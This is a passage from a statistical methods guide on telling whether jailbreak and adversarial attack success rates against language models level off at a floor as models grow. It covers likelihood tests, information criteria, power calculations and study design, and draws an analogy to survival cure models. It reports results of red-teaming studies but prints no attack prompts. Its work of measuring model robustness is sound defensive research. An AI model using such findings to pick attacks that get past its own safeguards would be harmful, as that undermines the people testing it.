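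The threshold also changes if the formula has a second bounded parameter. For example, an analyst might add a slowly decaying term with a non-negative weight, to allow for prompts that become harder to exploit only gradually. Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin (2025) simulated tests with two such parameters in *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic*. When the two estimates had a weak negative correlation, the 50:50 rule was nearly right, but it became too strict as the correlation strengthened. The estimates of a floor and a slow term should be negatively correlated, since each can account for the same flattening, so a threshold of 2.71 would miss some real floors.

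Simulation avoids most of these approximations. The analyst fits the pure power law, generates a thousand artificial data sets from it with the same model sizes, prompt counts and noise, and fits both formulas to each. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose test statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data.

Ignatov shows how misleading a test can be without this step. He checked whether the fitted floor of each of his 117 published error curves exceeded the highest floor that complete monotonicity allows, and 89 appeared to. But when he simulated sets of 117 curves that satisfied the condition by construction, an average of 100.3 per set appeared to violate it. The check searched many triples of points on each curve and kept the most extreme result.

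*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review of such problems, describes another option, which is to enlarge the allowed range so that zero is no longer on its boundary. Here the analyst would let E go negative during fitting and return to the threshold of 3.84. A clearly negative estimate would mean that the curve steepens on log-log axes, as a straight logit line does, and that the offset power law is the wrong formula.

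### What AIC, AICc and BIC add for a floor

An information criterion combines the quality of a fit with a penalty for the number of parameters, and the formula with the lower total wins. The three common ones are

- AIC = −2·ln L + 2K
- AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)
- BIC = −2·ln L + K·ln n

where L is the maximum likelihood, K is the number of estimated parameters and n is the number of data points. For least squares, −2·ln L becomes n·ln(RSS/n), where RSS is the residual sum of squares.

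Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain that AIC estimates how much information is lost when a formula approximates reality, up to a constant that is the same for every formula. AICc corrects this estimate for small samples, and they recommend it unless n is more than about 40 times K. They stress that K must include the error variance when the analyst estimates it from the residuals, so the pure power law has K = 3 (A, α and the variance) and the offset power law has K = 4. By their rule, the analyst would need about 160 model sizes to use plain AIC safely.

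With six sizes, the AICc penalty is 6 + 24/2 = 18 for the pure power law and 8 + 40/1 = 48 for the offset power law. Adding the floor therefore has to lower n·ln(RSS/n) by 30, which means the RSS must fall by a factor of e^(30/6), or about 148. With ten sizes, the penalties are 10 and 16, and a factor of e^(6/10), or about 1.8, is enough. Under AIC, the floor adds 2 to the penalty in both cases. The table gives the factor by which adding a floor must reduce the RSS before each method favours the offset power law.

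| Model sizes | AIC | BIC | AICc | One-sided t-test at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | undefined | 5.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 148 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

AICc divides by n − K − 1, which is zero for the offset power law with five sizes, so AICc is undefined. BIC's penalty per parameter is ln n, which is less than AIC's penalty of 2 when n is 7 or lower. BIC is therefore the most lenient of the three criteria in studies that small, despite its reputation for being strict.

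Suppose adding a floor to a fit over six sizes reduces the RSS 20-fold. AIC then favours the offset power law by 16 units, and AICc favours the pure power law by 12. Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb is that a formula within 2 units of the best has substantial support, one 4 to 7 units behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. By that rule, each criterion gives essentially no support to the formula the other selects.

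Both extremes have drawbacks. When there is no floor, AIC with six sizes selects a floor about 18% of the time. A 148-fold reduction on the running example's curve, with six sizes spread evenly over the same two decades, would require the noise in each rate to be about 0.4% of that rate. Measuring the largest model's rate that precisely would take about a million test prompts.

How the parameters are counted matters as much as which criterion is used. If the analyst leaves the error variance out of the count, the extra AICc penalty for adding a floor at six sizes drops from 30 to 10, and a 5.3-fold reduction in the residual sum of squares is enough to favor the floor. A paper that reports AICc values should therefore state K, the number of parameters counted.

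Much of the AICc penalty arises because six residuals give a poor estimate of the noise. If sampling is the only source of noise, the prompt counts already determine it. The analyst can then use a binomial likelihood with plain AIC, which selects a floor when adding one reduces the misfit by more than 2. When there is no floor, this happens about 8% of the time. BIC is ambiguous with a binomial likelihood because n could be the number of models or the total number of prompts. For six models with 500 prompts each, its penalty for the floor is 1.8 if n counts models and 8.0 if n counts prompts.

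Information criteria can also favor the same model by different margins. *Revisiting the electromagnetic perspective on the black hole mass distribution* (2026) compares formulas for the masses of 39 black holes. A single-peaked curve beats a two-peaked one by 6.2 units of BIC but only 1.9 units of AICc, which is marginal.

### A floor that one extra variable removed

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, used AICc on a problem similar to fitting an attack success curve. They trained neural networks of seven sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, to predict how metals respond to light. AICc selected a power law with a floor over a pure power law and two formulas whose slope changes partway. With seven sizes and the parameter count used above, AICc selects the floor over the pure power law only if the floor reduces RSS at least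 7.4-fold, so the flattening was clear.

Großmann and colleagues had trained all seven model sizes on the same 20,000 materials. When they also varied the amount of data and fitted one formula to both model size and data, they no longer needed a separate floor, because in that formula a shortage of data is enough to stop larger models from improving. AICc had correctly indicated that the curve levelled off, but the level was specific to 20,000 materials.

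An attack success curve could flatten for a similar reason if every model received the same amount of defence training. A criterion might then correctly select a floor for those models, even though more defence training might still lower that floor.

### Predicting the largest models

Information criteria measure how well a formula describes data like those already collected. The question about a floor concerns larger models, so it makes sense to fit each formula to the smaller models and see which better predicts the largest. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued for this kind of check. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to the same four formulas, fitting them to six training sets of 16 to 512 hours of driving and scoring their predictions for 1,024 and 2,048 hours.

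Testing predictions on held-out models doesn't require counting parameters, and a formula that bends to follow noise in the small models will usually predict badly. But one or two held-out models provide little evidence for choosing between the formulas. Suppose the running example's curve is sampled at six evenly spaced sizes and the largest is held out. A straight log-log line fitted to the exact rates of the other five predicts 5.4%, while the correct formula predicts the true rate, 6.0%. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the held-out rate is 1.1 points, about twice the gap between the predictions. The measured rate would be closer to the wrong prediction about 40% of the time, even with both formulas fitted to noise-free rates.

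Holding out the two largest models widens the gaps to 0.5 and 0.8 points, which are still smaller than the standard errors. It also leaves only four models for the fit and removes the ones closest to the floor, which provide the most information about it.

Short-range forecasts can also favour the formula that later turns out to be wrong. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) tracks the number of rules found by toy programs that search for equations. On short runs, a pure power law gave better held-out forecasts than a power law that levels off, but the formula that levels off did better on each of five long runs of at least 200 rounds. The short runs ended before the curve bent, so they could not determine that formula's extra parameter, and estimating it only added noise to the forecasts.

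A larger collection of curves gives held-out prediction more power. On Ignatov's left-out points, the pure power law had a median error of 4.4%, compared with 2.57% and 2.60% for his two three-parameter formulas. Both of those formulas have floors, so the near tie between them doesn't help distinguish a floor from slow decay. In his forecasts of the last third of each curve, the offset power law did better than the pure power law on 73.5% of the curves. He based his uncertainty estimates on the 117 curves rather than the 2,025 individual predictions because the predictions reuse the same measurements.

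Most of these error curves therefore bend, but the false floors in his simulations show that a curve can bend without levelling off. On 74% of the curves, a straight line between a left-out point's two neighbours on log-log axes predicted that point better than the offset power law did, and such a line does not estimate a limit.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues score predictions by the error in the logarithm of the rate, so a 10% error counts the same whether the rate is high or low. If no attack succeeds against the held-out model, that score is undefined, and the binomial log-likelihood can replace it.

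### Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian comparison uses the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the data's probability under one formula to its probability under the other. For the offset power law, this probability is an average over all possible values of the floor E, weighted by how plausible each value seemed before the data came in. These weights are the prior for E, and they can determine the result.

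Suppose a larger study estimates a floor of 2% with a standard error of 0.8 points, and suppose the error is roughly normal. The boundary test rejects zero with a p-value of 0.6%. The Bayes factor depends on the prior as follows:

| Prior for the floor | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 5% | 9 to 1 for a floor |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100% | 2.2 to 1 against a floor |
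| Spread evenly in logarithms from 0.001% to 10% | 3.7 to 1 for a floor |

The prior in the second row puts 95% of its weight on floors above 5%, even though it looks neutral. The data rule out floors that high, so the average probability of the data under this prior is low, and the Bayes factor favors the pure power law. The third prior puts half of its weight on floors below 0.1%, which fit about as well as a floor of zero, so the Bayes factor is closer to 1.

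BIC has the same problem. Burnham and Anderson describe it as an approximation to a Bayes factor, so it implies a prior for E, but that prior does not appear in the formula and an analyst can overlook it. They also warn that attempts at "noninformative" prior weights for whole models have hidden consequences, and the table shows that the same is true of the prior for a single parameter.

An analyst who wants a Bayes factor should choose the prior before fitting and also publish the results under several other reasonable priors. If the favored formula changes with the prior, the data are not enough to choose between the two.

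### Reporting an undecided fit

Failure to reject a floor of zero is very weak evidence that there is no floor, because this result is likely whether or not one exists. Most studies with five to ten sizes will not reject zero. In the running example, the floor is 2%, and the test still fails to reject zero 86% of the time.

An interval for E is more useful. In the running example, the profile likelihood gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 6.6%. If only large floors matter, an analyst can use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is slightly tighter at about 6%. A developer who wants the success rate to fall below 1% can't tell from these data whether it will. An analyst who claims that no important floor exists needs an upper bound below the level that matters, however large the p-value for E = 0 is.

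Confidence intervals for a floor near zero need the same care as the test. Suppose an unrestricted fit gives a floor of −3.2 points with a standard error of 3.2. The ordinary 68% interval runs from −6.4 to 0, so cutting off the impossible negative values leaves nothing above zero. In *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters*, Reiersrud, Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues (2026) calculate intervals using, at each candidate value, the test statistic's correct distribution, which changes gradually with distance from the boundary. In this example, their method gives a 68% interval from 0 to 0.9 points and a 95% interval from 0 to 3.5 points.

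They recommend publishing a confidence curve, which shows the intervals for all confidence levels in one plot. Readers can then see how strongly the data count against a floor of 1%, 2% or 5%, without depending on the author's choice of a 95% confidence level.

Forecasts should also reflect uncertainty about which formula is right. Burnham and Anderson recommend averaging the predictions of the candidate formulas instead of using only the best one. One common method gives each formula a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is its AIC minus the lowest AIC among the candidates. In the running example, with the exact rates as measurements and the noise known from the prompt counts, the offset power law's AIC is 1.7 higher than the pure power law's, so the weights are 30% and 70%. At x = 10,000, the offset power law predicts 2.4% and the pure power law 0.75%, which gives a weighted average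 of about 1.2%.

That average is only half of the true rate. Averaging makes the forecast less dependent on a near tie, but it keeps the criterion's penalty for the floor and covers only the formulas the analyst included. The separate forecasts belong next to the average, together with the range that the interval for E allows, which is 0.75% to about 6.7% at x = 10,000.

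## How many model sizes, prompts and decades would separate the two?

Most small studies don't distinguish a floor from slow decay, so it helps to calculate, before training any models, how large a study must be. The calculation here tests for a floor against a pure power law. Another formula without a floor would give different numbers, as the logit line did.

### The power calculation

Suppose an analyst tests three model sizes, each larger than the last by the same factor, with n prompts per size. The signal of a floor is the bend on log-log axes, measured as before by the second difference

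c = ln p1 − 2·ln p2 + ln p3

which is zero for a pure power law. An estimate of ln p from n prompts has a variance of about v/n, where v = (1 − p)/p. The middle rate enters c with a weight of 2, so its variance counts four times:

variance of c = (v1 + 4·v2 + v3)/n

A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a floor if the measured c is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true c must be 0.842 standard errors above it, or 2.487 in total. Squaring this and solving for n gives

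n = 6.18·(v1 + 4·v2 + v3)/c²

Over two decades of x, the running example has rates of 42%, 14.65% and 6%. The signal c is 0.161, and the values of v are 1.38, 5.83 and 15.67, so the sum in brackets is 40.4 and n is about 9,700. The table shows the same calculation for other ranges that start at x = 1, and for the same curve with a floor of 0.5%, p = 0.005 + 0.4·x^(−0.5).

| Decades | Signal c, floor of 2% | Prompts per size, floor of 2% | Signal c, floor of 0.5% | Prompts per size, floor of 0.5% |
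|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 190,000 | 0.007 | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 0.161 | 9,700 | 0.053 | 109,000 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 1,740 | 0.210 | 14,900 |
| 4 | 1.030 | 610 | 0.588 | 3,500 |

Range matters far more than the number of prompts. If the curve bent equally sharply everywhere, doubling the range would quadruple c and cut the number of prompts 16-fold. Going from one decade to two actually cuts it 20-fold, because the curve bends more as it nears the floor. (The formula is only approximate in the last row, where 610 prompts would give about 15 successes against the largest model. A simulation would be safer for a final design.)

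The exponent matters as much as the range. If the exponent were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the analyst would need a range of four decades for 9,700 prompts per size to be enough.

Ruling out a floor takes a study of about the same size. If the true curve is a pure power law that passes through 42% and 6%, excluding a 2% floor with the same error rates takes roughly 9,200 prompts per model size over two decades.

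### Noise that more prompts cannot remove

Two models that differ only in their random training seeds can have different true success rates. Suppose this run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the rate, or 0.10 in ln p. With one model at each of three sizes, it adds (1 + 4 + 1)·0.10² = 0.06 to the variance of c, however many prompts the analyst uses. The standard error of c then cannot fall below 0.245, so 80% power requires a signal of at least 0.61.

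| Decades | Highest possible power, floor of 2% | Noise limit for 80% power, floor of 2% | Highest possible power, floor of 0.5% | Noise limit for 80% power, floor of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.4% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.6% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 66% | 8.2% | 22% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 99% | 17% | 77% | 9.7% |

The power columns assume 10% run-to-run noise and unlimited prompts. Each noise limit is the largest run-to-run noise at which enough prompts could still give 80% power. With 10% noise and a floor of 2%, only the four-decade design can reach 80% power, and it needs about 940 prompts per size instead of 610.

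Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) directly measured run-to-run noise for jailbreaks in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data sets, three times on each with different seeds. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models. According to their automatic judge, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average.

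A single model's rate typically differed from its data set's average by 3.44 percentage points. Pretraining contributed a standard deviation of 2.7 points, safety training 2.1, and the random sampling of answers only 0.15, so sampling more answers would have done almost nothing to reduce the variation.

An error of 3.44 points is 6.5% of the average rate. The noise could be larger relative to the rate near a floor. If it is constant on the logit scale, it would be about 14% of a low rate, so 10% is a reasonable figure for planning. The scatter in Ignatov's published curves of ordinary test error is of a similar order of magnitude, typically about 5% where he could estimate it.

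Repeating only the safety training reduces the error less than repeating the pretraining. In the study by Chang and colleagues, one pretrained model with four safety-training seeds had an error of 2.93 points, while two pretrained models with one seed each had an error of 2.43. Reducing the error to one point would take 12 pretrained models. For larger models, this would require a lot of compute. In an earlier study that Chang and colleagues cite, each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

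### Extra runs against extra sizes

The next table compares ways to study the running example over three decades with 10% run-to-run noise, assuming that each model gets its own independent prompts and that the analyst knows the size of the noise.

| Runs at the small, middle and large size | Models in total | Prompts per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Impossible (66% at most) |
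| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 3,300 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 9 | 2,200 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 10 | 850 |
| Ten evenly spaced sizes, one run each | 10 | 4,300 |

Ten models at three sizes need about a fifth as many prompts per model to distinguish a floor from slow decay as ten models at ten evenly spaced sizes. Most of the evenly spaced models lie between the middle and the ends of the size range, where a bent curve is close to its best straight-line fit, so they help little in detecting the bend.

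Repeated runs also provide an estimate of the noise. Three models with one run each cannot, because fitting a two-parameter line leaves only c, and one value is not enough to estimate both the bend and the noise.

Three model sizes can show that a curve bends, but testing whether it bends as the offset power law predicts takes more. Five or six sizes, with repeated runs at the smallest, middle and largest, would be a sensible compromise.

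With data spanning two decades, adding runs is an inefficient way to separate the two curves. Even with unlimited prompts, the analyst would need 15 runs at each of the three sizes to reach 80% power.

### When all models share one prompt set

The power formula treats the errors at different sizes as independent, but most studies test every model on the same prompts. Sharing prompts usually helps. If the prompt set contains too many easy prompts and this raises every success rate by 10%, each ln p rises by the same amount, which cancels in c because the weights 1, −2 and 1 add up to zero.

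If any prompt that succeeds against one model also succeeds against all smaller ones, the variance of c drops to (v3 − v1)/n, and the running example needs 3,400 prompts over two decades instead of 9,700. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. Chang and colleagues found that success rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.81 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, after correcting for sampling noise. Single random answers to each prompt would correlate less, and models of different sizes may also agree less, so the number of prompts needed is probably between 3,400 and 9,700.

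Sharing prompts doesn't reduce run-to-run noise or correct the estimated floor, which would still be 10% too high in the example above. An analyst who wants the floor for that prompt set, rather than for a wider population of prompts, can increase n by sampling several answers to each prompt.

The analysis has to account for the models sharing prompts. One way is to resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's results from all models together. Treating the results as independent would usually overstate the variance of c and so miss real floors.

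A shared set of prompts can also be biased towards succeeding on one model. When Chang and colleagues selected the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, those prompts worked about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run. If a benchmark's creators found their prompts by attacking the smallest model in a family, that model's attack success rate could be too high by a similar amount. This would add about 0.07 to c, nearly half of the signal from a 2% floor over two decades.

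### What Pythia and Qwen2.5 could have revealed

The ten Pythia models that Howe and colleagues tested span about 3.2 decades of model size. The five Qwen2.5 models span about 1.4 decades, or 1.1 in the adversarial training experiments, where the largest model had seven billion parameters. To see what floors such designs could detect, suppose the success rate starts at roughly 42%, the part above the floor decays with an exponent of 0.5, and every model faces 500 independent prompts, the number of examples the study used after adversarial training.

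| Design | Smallest floor detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| Pythia, no run-to-run noise | 2.3% |
| Pythia, 10% run-to-run noise | 4% |
| Pythia, exponent of 0.25, no run-to-run noise | None (power of 47% at best) |
| Qwen2.5, no run-to-run noise | None (power of 30% at best) |

The Pythia rows treat the ten sizes as evenly spaced. "None" means that a floor would be undetectable at any height. Raising the floor bends the curve more up to some height, then less, because a higher floor leaves less of the rate to decay.

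The Pythia family is large enough to reveal a floor of a few percent only if the success rate falls quickly. With Qwen2.5, a straight line on log-log axes would be weak evidence against a floor, whatever the floor's height.

Howe and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the model had been right before the attack, so some of their tests had fewer usable examples. On the task of judging which conversation is more helpful, the smallest models were right about 61% to 67% of the time, so 500 examples would leave about 300 to 335.

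For each undefended classifier, the median is over seeds that varied only the training applied to a single pretrained model of that size. If the noise came from the same sources in the same proportions as in the jailbreak study, taking the median over three such seeds would reduce it only from 3.4 points to about 3.0.

This noise may have less effect on a curve against defence compute, because all of the curve's points come from the same pretrained model. If that model's attack success rates are always 10% too high, the error cancels in c. But the range was short, at 0.7 decades of adversarial training rounds for the largest Pythia model and 1.8 for the smallest.

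### Where to place the models

Statisticians have studied a nearly identical problem in drug trials. Written in terms of ln N, the offset power law is a constant plus a decaying exponential, which is also a standard formula for the response to a dose. A D-optimal design minimizes the joint uncertainty about the formula's three parameters. *Bayesian D-optimal designs for error-in-variables models* (2016) proves that, under maximum likelihood estimation, the D-optimal three-dose design puts equal numbers of observations at zero dose, the highest dose and one dose in between.

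The best position for the middle model depends on the kind of error. If every rate had the same absolute error, the D-optimal choice for the running example over three decades would be x = 6, about a quarter of the way along the logarithmic axis. If sampling noise is the only error, moving the model from the middle to a third of the way along reduces the number of prompts needed to detect the bend from 1,740 per size to about 1,480. If run-to-run noise dominates, the best position is close to the middle. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of noise is larger loses little by choosing the middle.

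These positions depend on the exponent, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Dette (2004), in *Optimal designs for a class of nonlinear regression models*, notes that such designs require an initial guess of the parameters. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with several plausible exponents and choosing a design that works tolerably well for all of them.

Dividing the prompts unevenly among the models can reduce the total needed. If sampling is the only noise, the best split over two decades gives 12% of the prompts to the smallest model, 48% to the middle one and 40% to the largest, which lowers the total from 29,000 to about 23,800.

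The signal also depends on where the range lies. In the running example, it is 0.16 over the two decades from x = 1 to x = 100, and 0.30 over the two from x = 100 to x = 10,000. With one run per size and 10% noise, the highest possible power is 16% over the lower range and 34% over the higher one. Extending a range downwards takes little compute, but it eventually includes models on which the attack nearly always succeeds, where the offset power law no longer applies.

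Existing model families rarely have equally spaced sizes. A straight line then no longer makes c zero, and the analyst has to replace it with

(1 − t)·ln p1 − ln p2 + t·ln p3

where t is the middle model's position between the ends on the logarithmic axis, from 0 to 1. Ignoring uneven spacing can cause serious errors. Ignatov found no set of four equally spaced models on any of his 117 published curves when he took each set from across the curve's full range. A related test for the shape of a curve, which uses four points, wrongly rejected a true formula 54% of the time with that spacing and no noise at all. With equal spacing, it never did.

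### Splitting a budget

Recent work on planning scaling studies mostly concerns training loss. It is useful here, but its goal is usually to predict a larger model's loss, and the best study design for that can be a bad design for finding a floor.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) works out how an error at each tested size affects a straight-line forecast on log-log axes. With four equally spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond them, an error at the largest size shifts the forecast by the same amount. An error at the smallest or third size shifts it by half as much, and an error at the second has no effect. The paper's example therefore uses most of its compute on the largest size and only one run on the second.

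That allocation follows from fitting a straight line, which in effect treats the floor as known. A test for a bend weights the two inner sizes as heavily as the two outer ones, so a study of floors that copied the allocation would collect too little data at the inner sizes.

Their experiments also show that a floor is hard to estimate from a short range of model sizes. They repeatedly fitted an offset formula to the losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, a range of less than one decade, using 128 training runs each time. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. When they compared two ways of building a language model, the result for very large models depended on whether the two shared a floor. They recommend a few well-separated sizes over many close together.

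Training settings can distort the curve at small model sizes. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 trial configurations per size, and got an accurate one only with 256. They measured loss, but if poor settings also raised attack success by 10% for the smallest model alone, c would increase by 0.095, which is more than half the signal from a 2% floor over two decades.

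The choice between a wider range of model sizes and more training runs depends on how training costs grow with model size. Both designs in the next table reach 80% power for the running example with 10% run-to-run noise. Costs are in units of one training run at the smallest size.

| Design | Prompts per model | Cost if proportional to size | Cost if proportional to size squared |
|---|---|---|---|
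| Two decades, with 40, 40 and 8 runs | 1,540 | 1,240 | 84,000 |
| Three decades, with 4, 4 and 1 runs | 2,200 | 1,130 | 1.0 million |

Training compute is proportional to model size if every model trains on the same amount of data, and to size squared if the data grow in proportion to the model. In the second case, repeating small runs takes about a twelfth of the compute needed to add a decade of model size.

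However, the cheaper design relies more on the formula. Its signal is only 0.16, compared with 0.50 over three decades, so a modest error in the assumed shape could produce or hide the whole effect. The longer range is preferable if it costs about the same, and the 88-model design is hard to recommend without separate evidence for the formula.

An analyst can also choose the runs one at a time. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a scaling law to the runs completed so far and keep several plausible sets of parameters. They then pick the run that should most reduce uncertainty about large models, after a penalty for cost. They tested this method on 65 scaling laws from eight areas of language-model training. In most areas, the chosen runs cost 10% as much as all the available runs, and in two areas where costs varied less, they cost 50% as much.

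They scored predictions for the largest models by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Their method averaged 0.79, compared with 0.61 using the more expensive half of the runs and 0.32 using the cheaper half.

The same idea can be applied to a floor by fitting curves with and without one, then testing the model size where their predictions differ most per dollar spent. Li and colleagues warn that their method may be less reliable if the assumed formula is badly wrong, for instance if behaviour changes abruptly beyond the tested sizes.

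Methods that assume no floor can't be used this way. In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) train many models briefly and repeatedly give more compute to the most promising ones. This saved up to 98.7% of the compute needed for an accurate scaling law. But they fit a pure power law, and their method stops training models that look unlikely to reach the lowest loss. A study of floors needs good measurements at all sizes, including those with high success rates.

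### A planning procedure

1. Choose the smallest floor that would change a decision, such as 1%, and fix the attack, attack budget, judge and prompt set.
2. Estimate the starting success rate and the exponent from a pilot study. Plan for the lowest plausible exponent as well as the most likely one.
3. Calculate c for the available range. If c is less than about six times the expected run-to-run noise in ln p, one run at each of three sizes cannot reach 80% power with any number of prompts.
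4. Extend the range if the budget allows. Otherwise add pretraining runs at the ends and the middle, and repeat some of them to measure the noise.
5. Calculate the number of prompts from the noise that remains, and give more of them to the middle and largest models.
6. Simulate the whole study with and without a floor, using the planned fitting method. Include at least one other zero-floor formula, and check how often the analysis reports a floor that isn't there.
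7. If the design still falls short, plan to report an upper bound on the floor instead of a choice between the two formulas.

The sample sizes in this section hold only if the true curve is an offset power law, the alternative is a pure power law, and the noise behaves as assumed. If the curve has no floor but decays more slowly than a power law, a larger sample makes a false report of a floor more likely.

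## How do medical statisticians decide that a survival curve has levelled off?

Cancer researchers have faced a similar problem since the 1940s. After a treatment, the share of patients free of relapse often falls quickly and then flattens. The remaining patients may be cured, in which case the curve has reached a floor, or they may still be relapsing slowly.

The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of patients who have not relapsed by each point in time. It starts at 100% and steps down at each relapse, so if 40 patients are under observation and one relapses, the curve falls by a fortieth of its current height. Statisticians call patients censored if they leave the study, or reach its end, without relapsing, and count them as under observation until then. The cure fraction is the share of patients who would never relapse, however long the study lasted.

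The standard formula, known as the mixture cure model, is

S(t) = π + (1 − π)·S0(t)

where S(t) is the share of all patients free of relapse at time t, π is the cure fraction, and S0(t) is the same share among the uncured, which falls to zero. Here π corresponds to the floor E, (1 − π)·S0(t) to the decaying part A·N^(−α), and the end of the study to the largest model tested. If S0 behaves like C·t^(−α) at long times, the curve's tail is an offset power law with E = π and A = (1 − π)·C.

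In attack success curves, test prompts take the place of patients. A prompt "relapses" when models become large enough to resist it, and a "cured" prompt works against models of every size. A high plateau is therefore bad for a model's developer, although it is good for patients in the medical case.

### Why the study's length matters

Suppose a study ends after ten years with 40% of patients free of relapse. Any cure fraction π from 0 to 40% fits the data perfectly if S0(t), the relapse-free curve for uncured patients, equals (S(t) − π)/(1 − π) up to year ten. If π is 25%, a fifth of the uncured patients have yet to relapse, while if π is 0, everyone will eventually relapse. Only an assumption about the shape of S0 can narrow this range, and the same is true of attack curves.

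*Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* (Bremhorst and Lambert, 2013) gives the usual definition of sufficient follow-up, which is that the longest possible observation must exceed the longest time any uncured patient takes to relapse. Under that condition, the plateau of the Kaplan-Meier curve approaches the cure fraction as the number of patients grows. If the study is shorter, the plateau overstates the cure fraction by (1 − π)·S0, with S0 evaluated at the end of the study, however many patients take part. In the example with π = 25%, that is 15 percentage points.

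A study that is too short still allows some comparisons. For a related cure model, Bremhorst and Lambert prove that the effects of patients' characteristics remain identifiable if no characteristic influences both the chance of cure and the timing of relapse.

### Tests based on the gap after the last relapse

In the 1990s, the statisticians Maller and Zhou proposed tests in which the analyst assumes that follow-up is too short (the null hypothesis) unless the data contradict it. The analyst measures the gap between the last relapse and the longest observation, then counts the relapses in a window of equal length just before the last relapse. If many patients relapsed in the window and none in the gap, relapses have probably stopped.

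With N relapses in the window and n patients in the study, the original p-value is (1 − N/n)^n, or roughly e^(−N), so three relapses are enough to reject the null at about the 5% level. This test proved too lenient, and a later version uses the statistic Q = N/n with a stricter threshold. Analysts had to find the critical values of Q by simulation until Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar derived its distribution in *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (2021).

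*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies the Q test to 261 leukaemia patients. The last event (a relapse, a death or a failed initial treatment) came on day 1,679, and the longest observation lasted 2,659 days. The gap is 980 days, so the window starts 980 days before the last event, on day 699. It contains 19 events, which is above the critical value of 9.41, so by this test, follow-up is sufficient.

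Even the stricter version rejects too often. Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, simulated relapse times with no upper limit in studies of limited length, so follow-up was always too short by the classical definition. At a nominal 5% level, the Q test wrongly classified follow-up as sufficient in 8.5% to 21.4% of the simulated studies.

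The error rate was highest in the longest studies, where errors mattered least. By the end of those studies, only about 3% of the uncured patients had not yet relapsed, so the plateau was at most 2.5 points too high. In the shortest studies, about 21% had not yet relapsed, and the test still indicated that follow-up was sufficient around 10% of the time.

### Extrapolating the tail

Another approach is to estimate how much further the curve will fall. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2018), in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes*, assume that relapse times have a power-law tail. They read the Kaplan-Meier curve at three times, each a fixed multiple of the one before, with the last at the end of the study. Rearranging their estimator gives exactly the three-point formula for the floor of an attack curve.

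The simulated studies each had 1,000 patients, with study length expressed as a fraction of the time by which 95% of the uncured would relapse. The estimator usually worked well once the study covered about 60% of that time, though the worst case needed 80%. The power-law tails in these simulations had exponents of 0.67, 1 and 2, all steeper than the running example's 0.5. In one group of 1,464 women with advanced breast cancer, the correction lowered the estimated cure fraction from 43% to 32%.

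Xie and colleagues turned a similar estimate into a test whose null hypothesis is that follow-up is sufficient. Their statistic is the height of the plateau minus the extrapolated cure fraction. The extrapolation uses points equally spaced in time, which suits tails that fall faster than a power law. For 8,618 breast cancer patients followed for up to 18.9 years, the plateau was 65.6% and the extrapolated cure fraction was 57.7%. The p-value was 0.046, so they rejected the null hypothesis.

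The theory behind the extrapolation applies to closely spaced times near the end of the study, but in simulations the test worked best with times spread over almost the whole study. For the breast cancer patients, the three times were 2.2, 10.6 and 18.9 years, so the estimate assumes that one tail formula holds from the third year on.

The test also has little power in small studies. In simulations with exponential relapse times, a 30% cure fraction and 400 patients, it detected insufficient follow-up only 20% of the time when 13.5% of uncured patients had yet to relapse. With 1,800 patients, it did so about 70% of the time.

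*Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation* (2025) estimates the cure fraction and the tail's shape parameter in a single fit, but it still has to assume a class of tails.

### Requiring evidence that the study was long enough

In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, Yuen and Musta (2024) return to the null hypothesis that follow-up is too short. They argue that wrongly assuming sufficient follow-up is the more serious error, because it leads to wrong conclusions about the cure fraction. They also count follow-up as sufficient if less than a stated fraction ε of the uncured, such as 1%, would relapse after the study ends, rather than requiring that later relapses be impossible.

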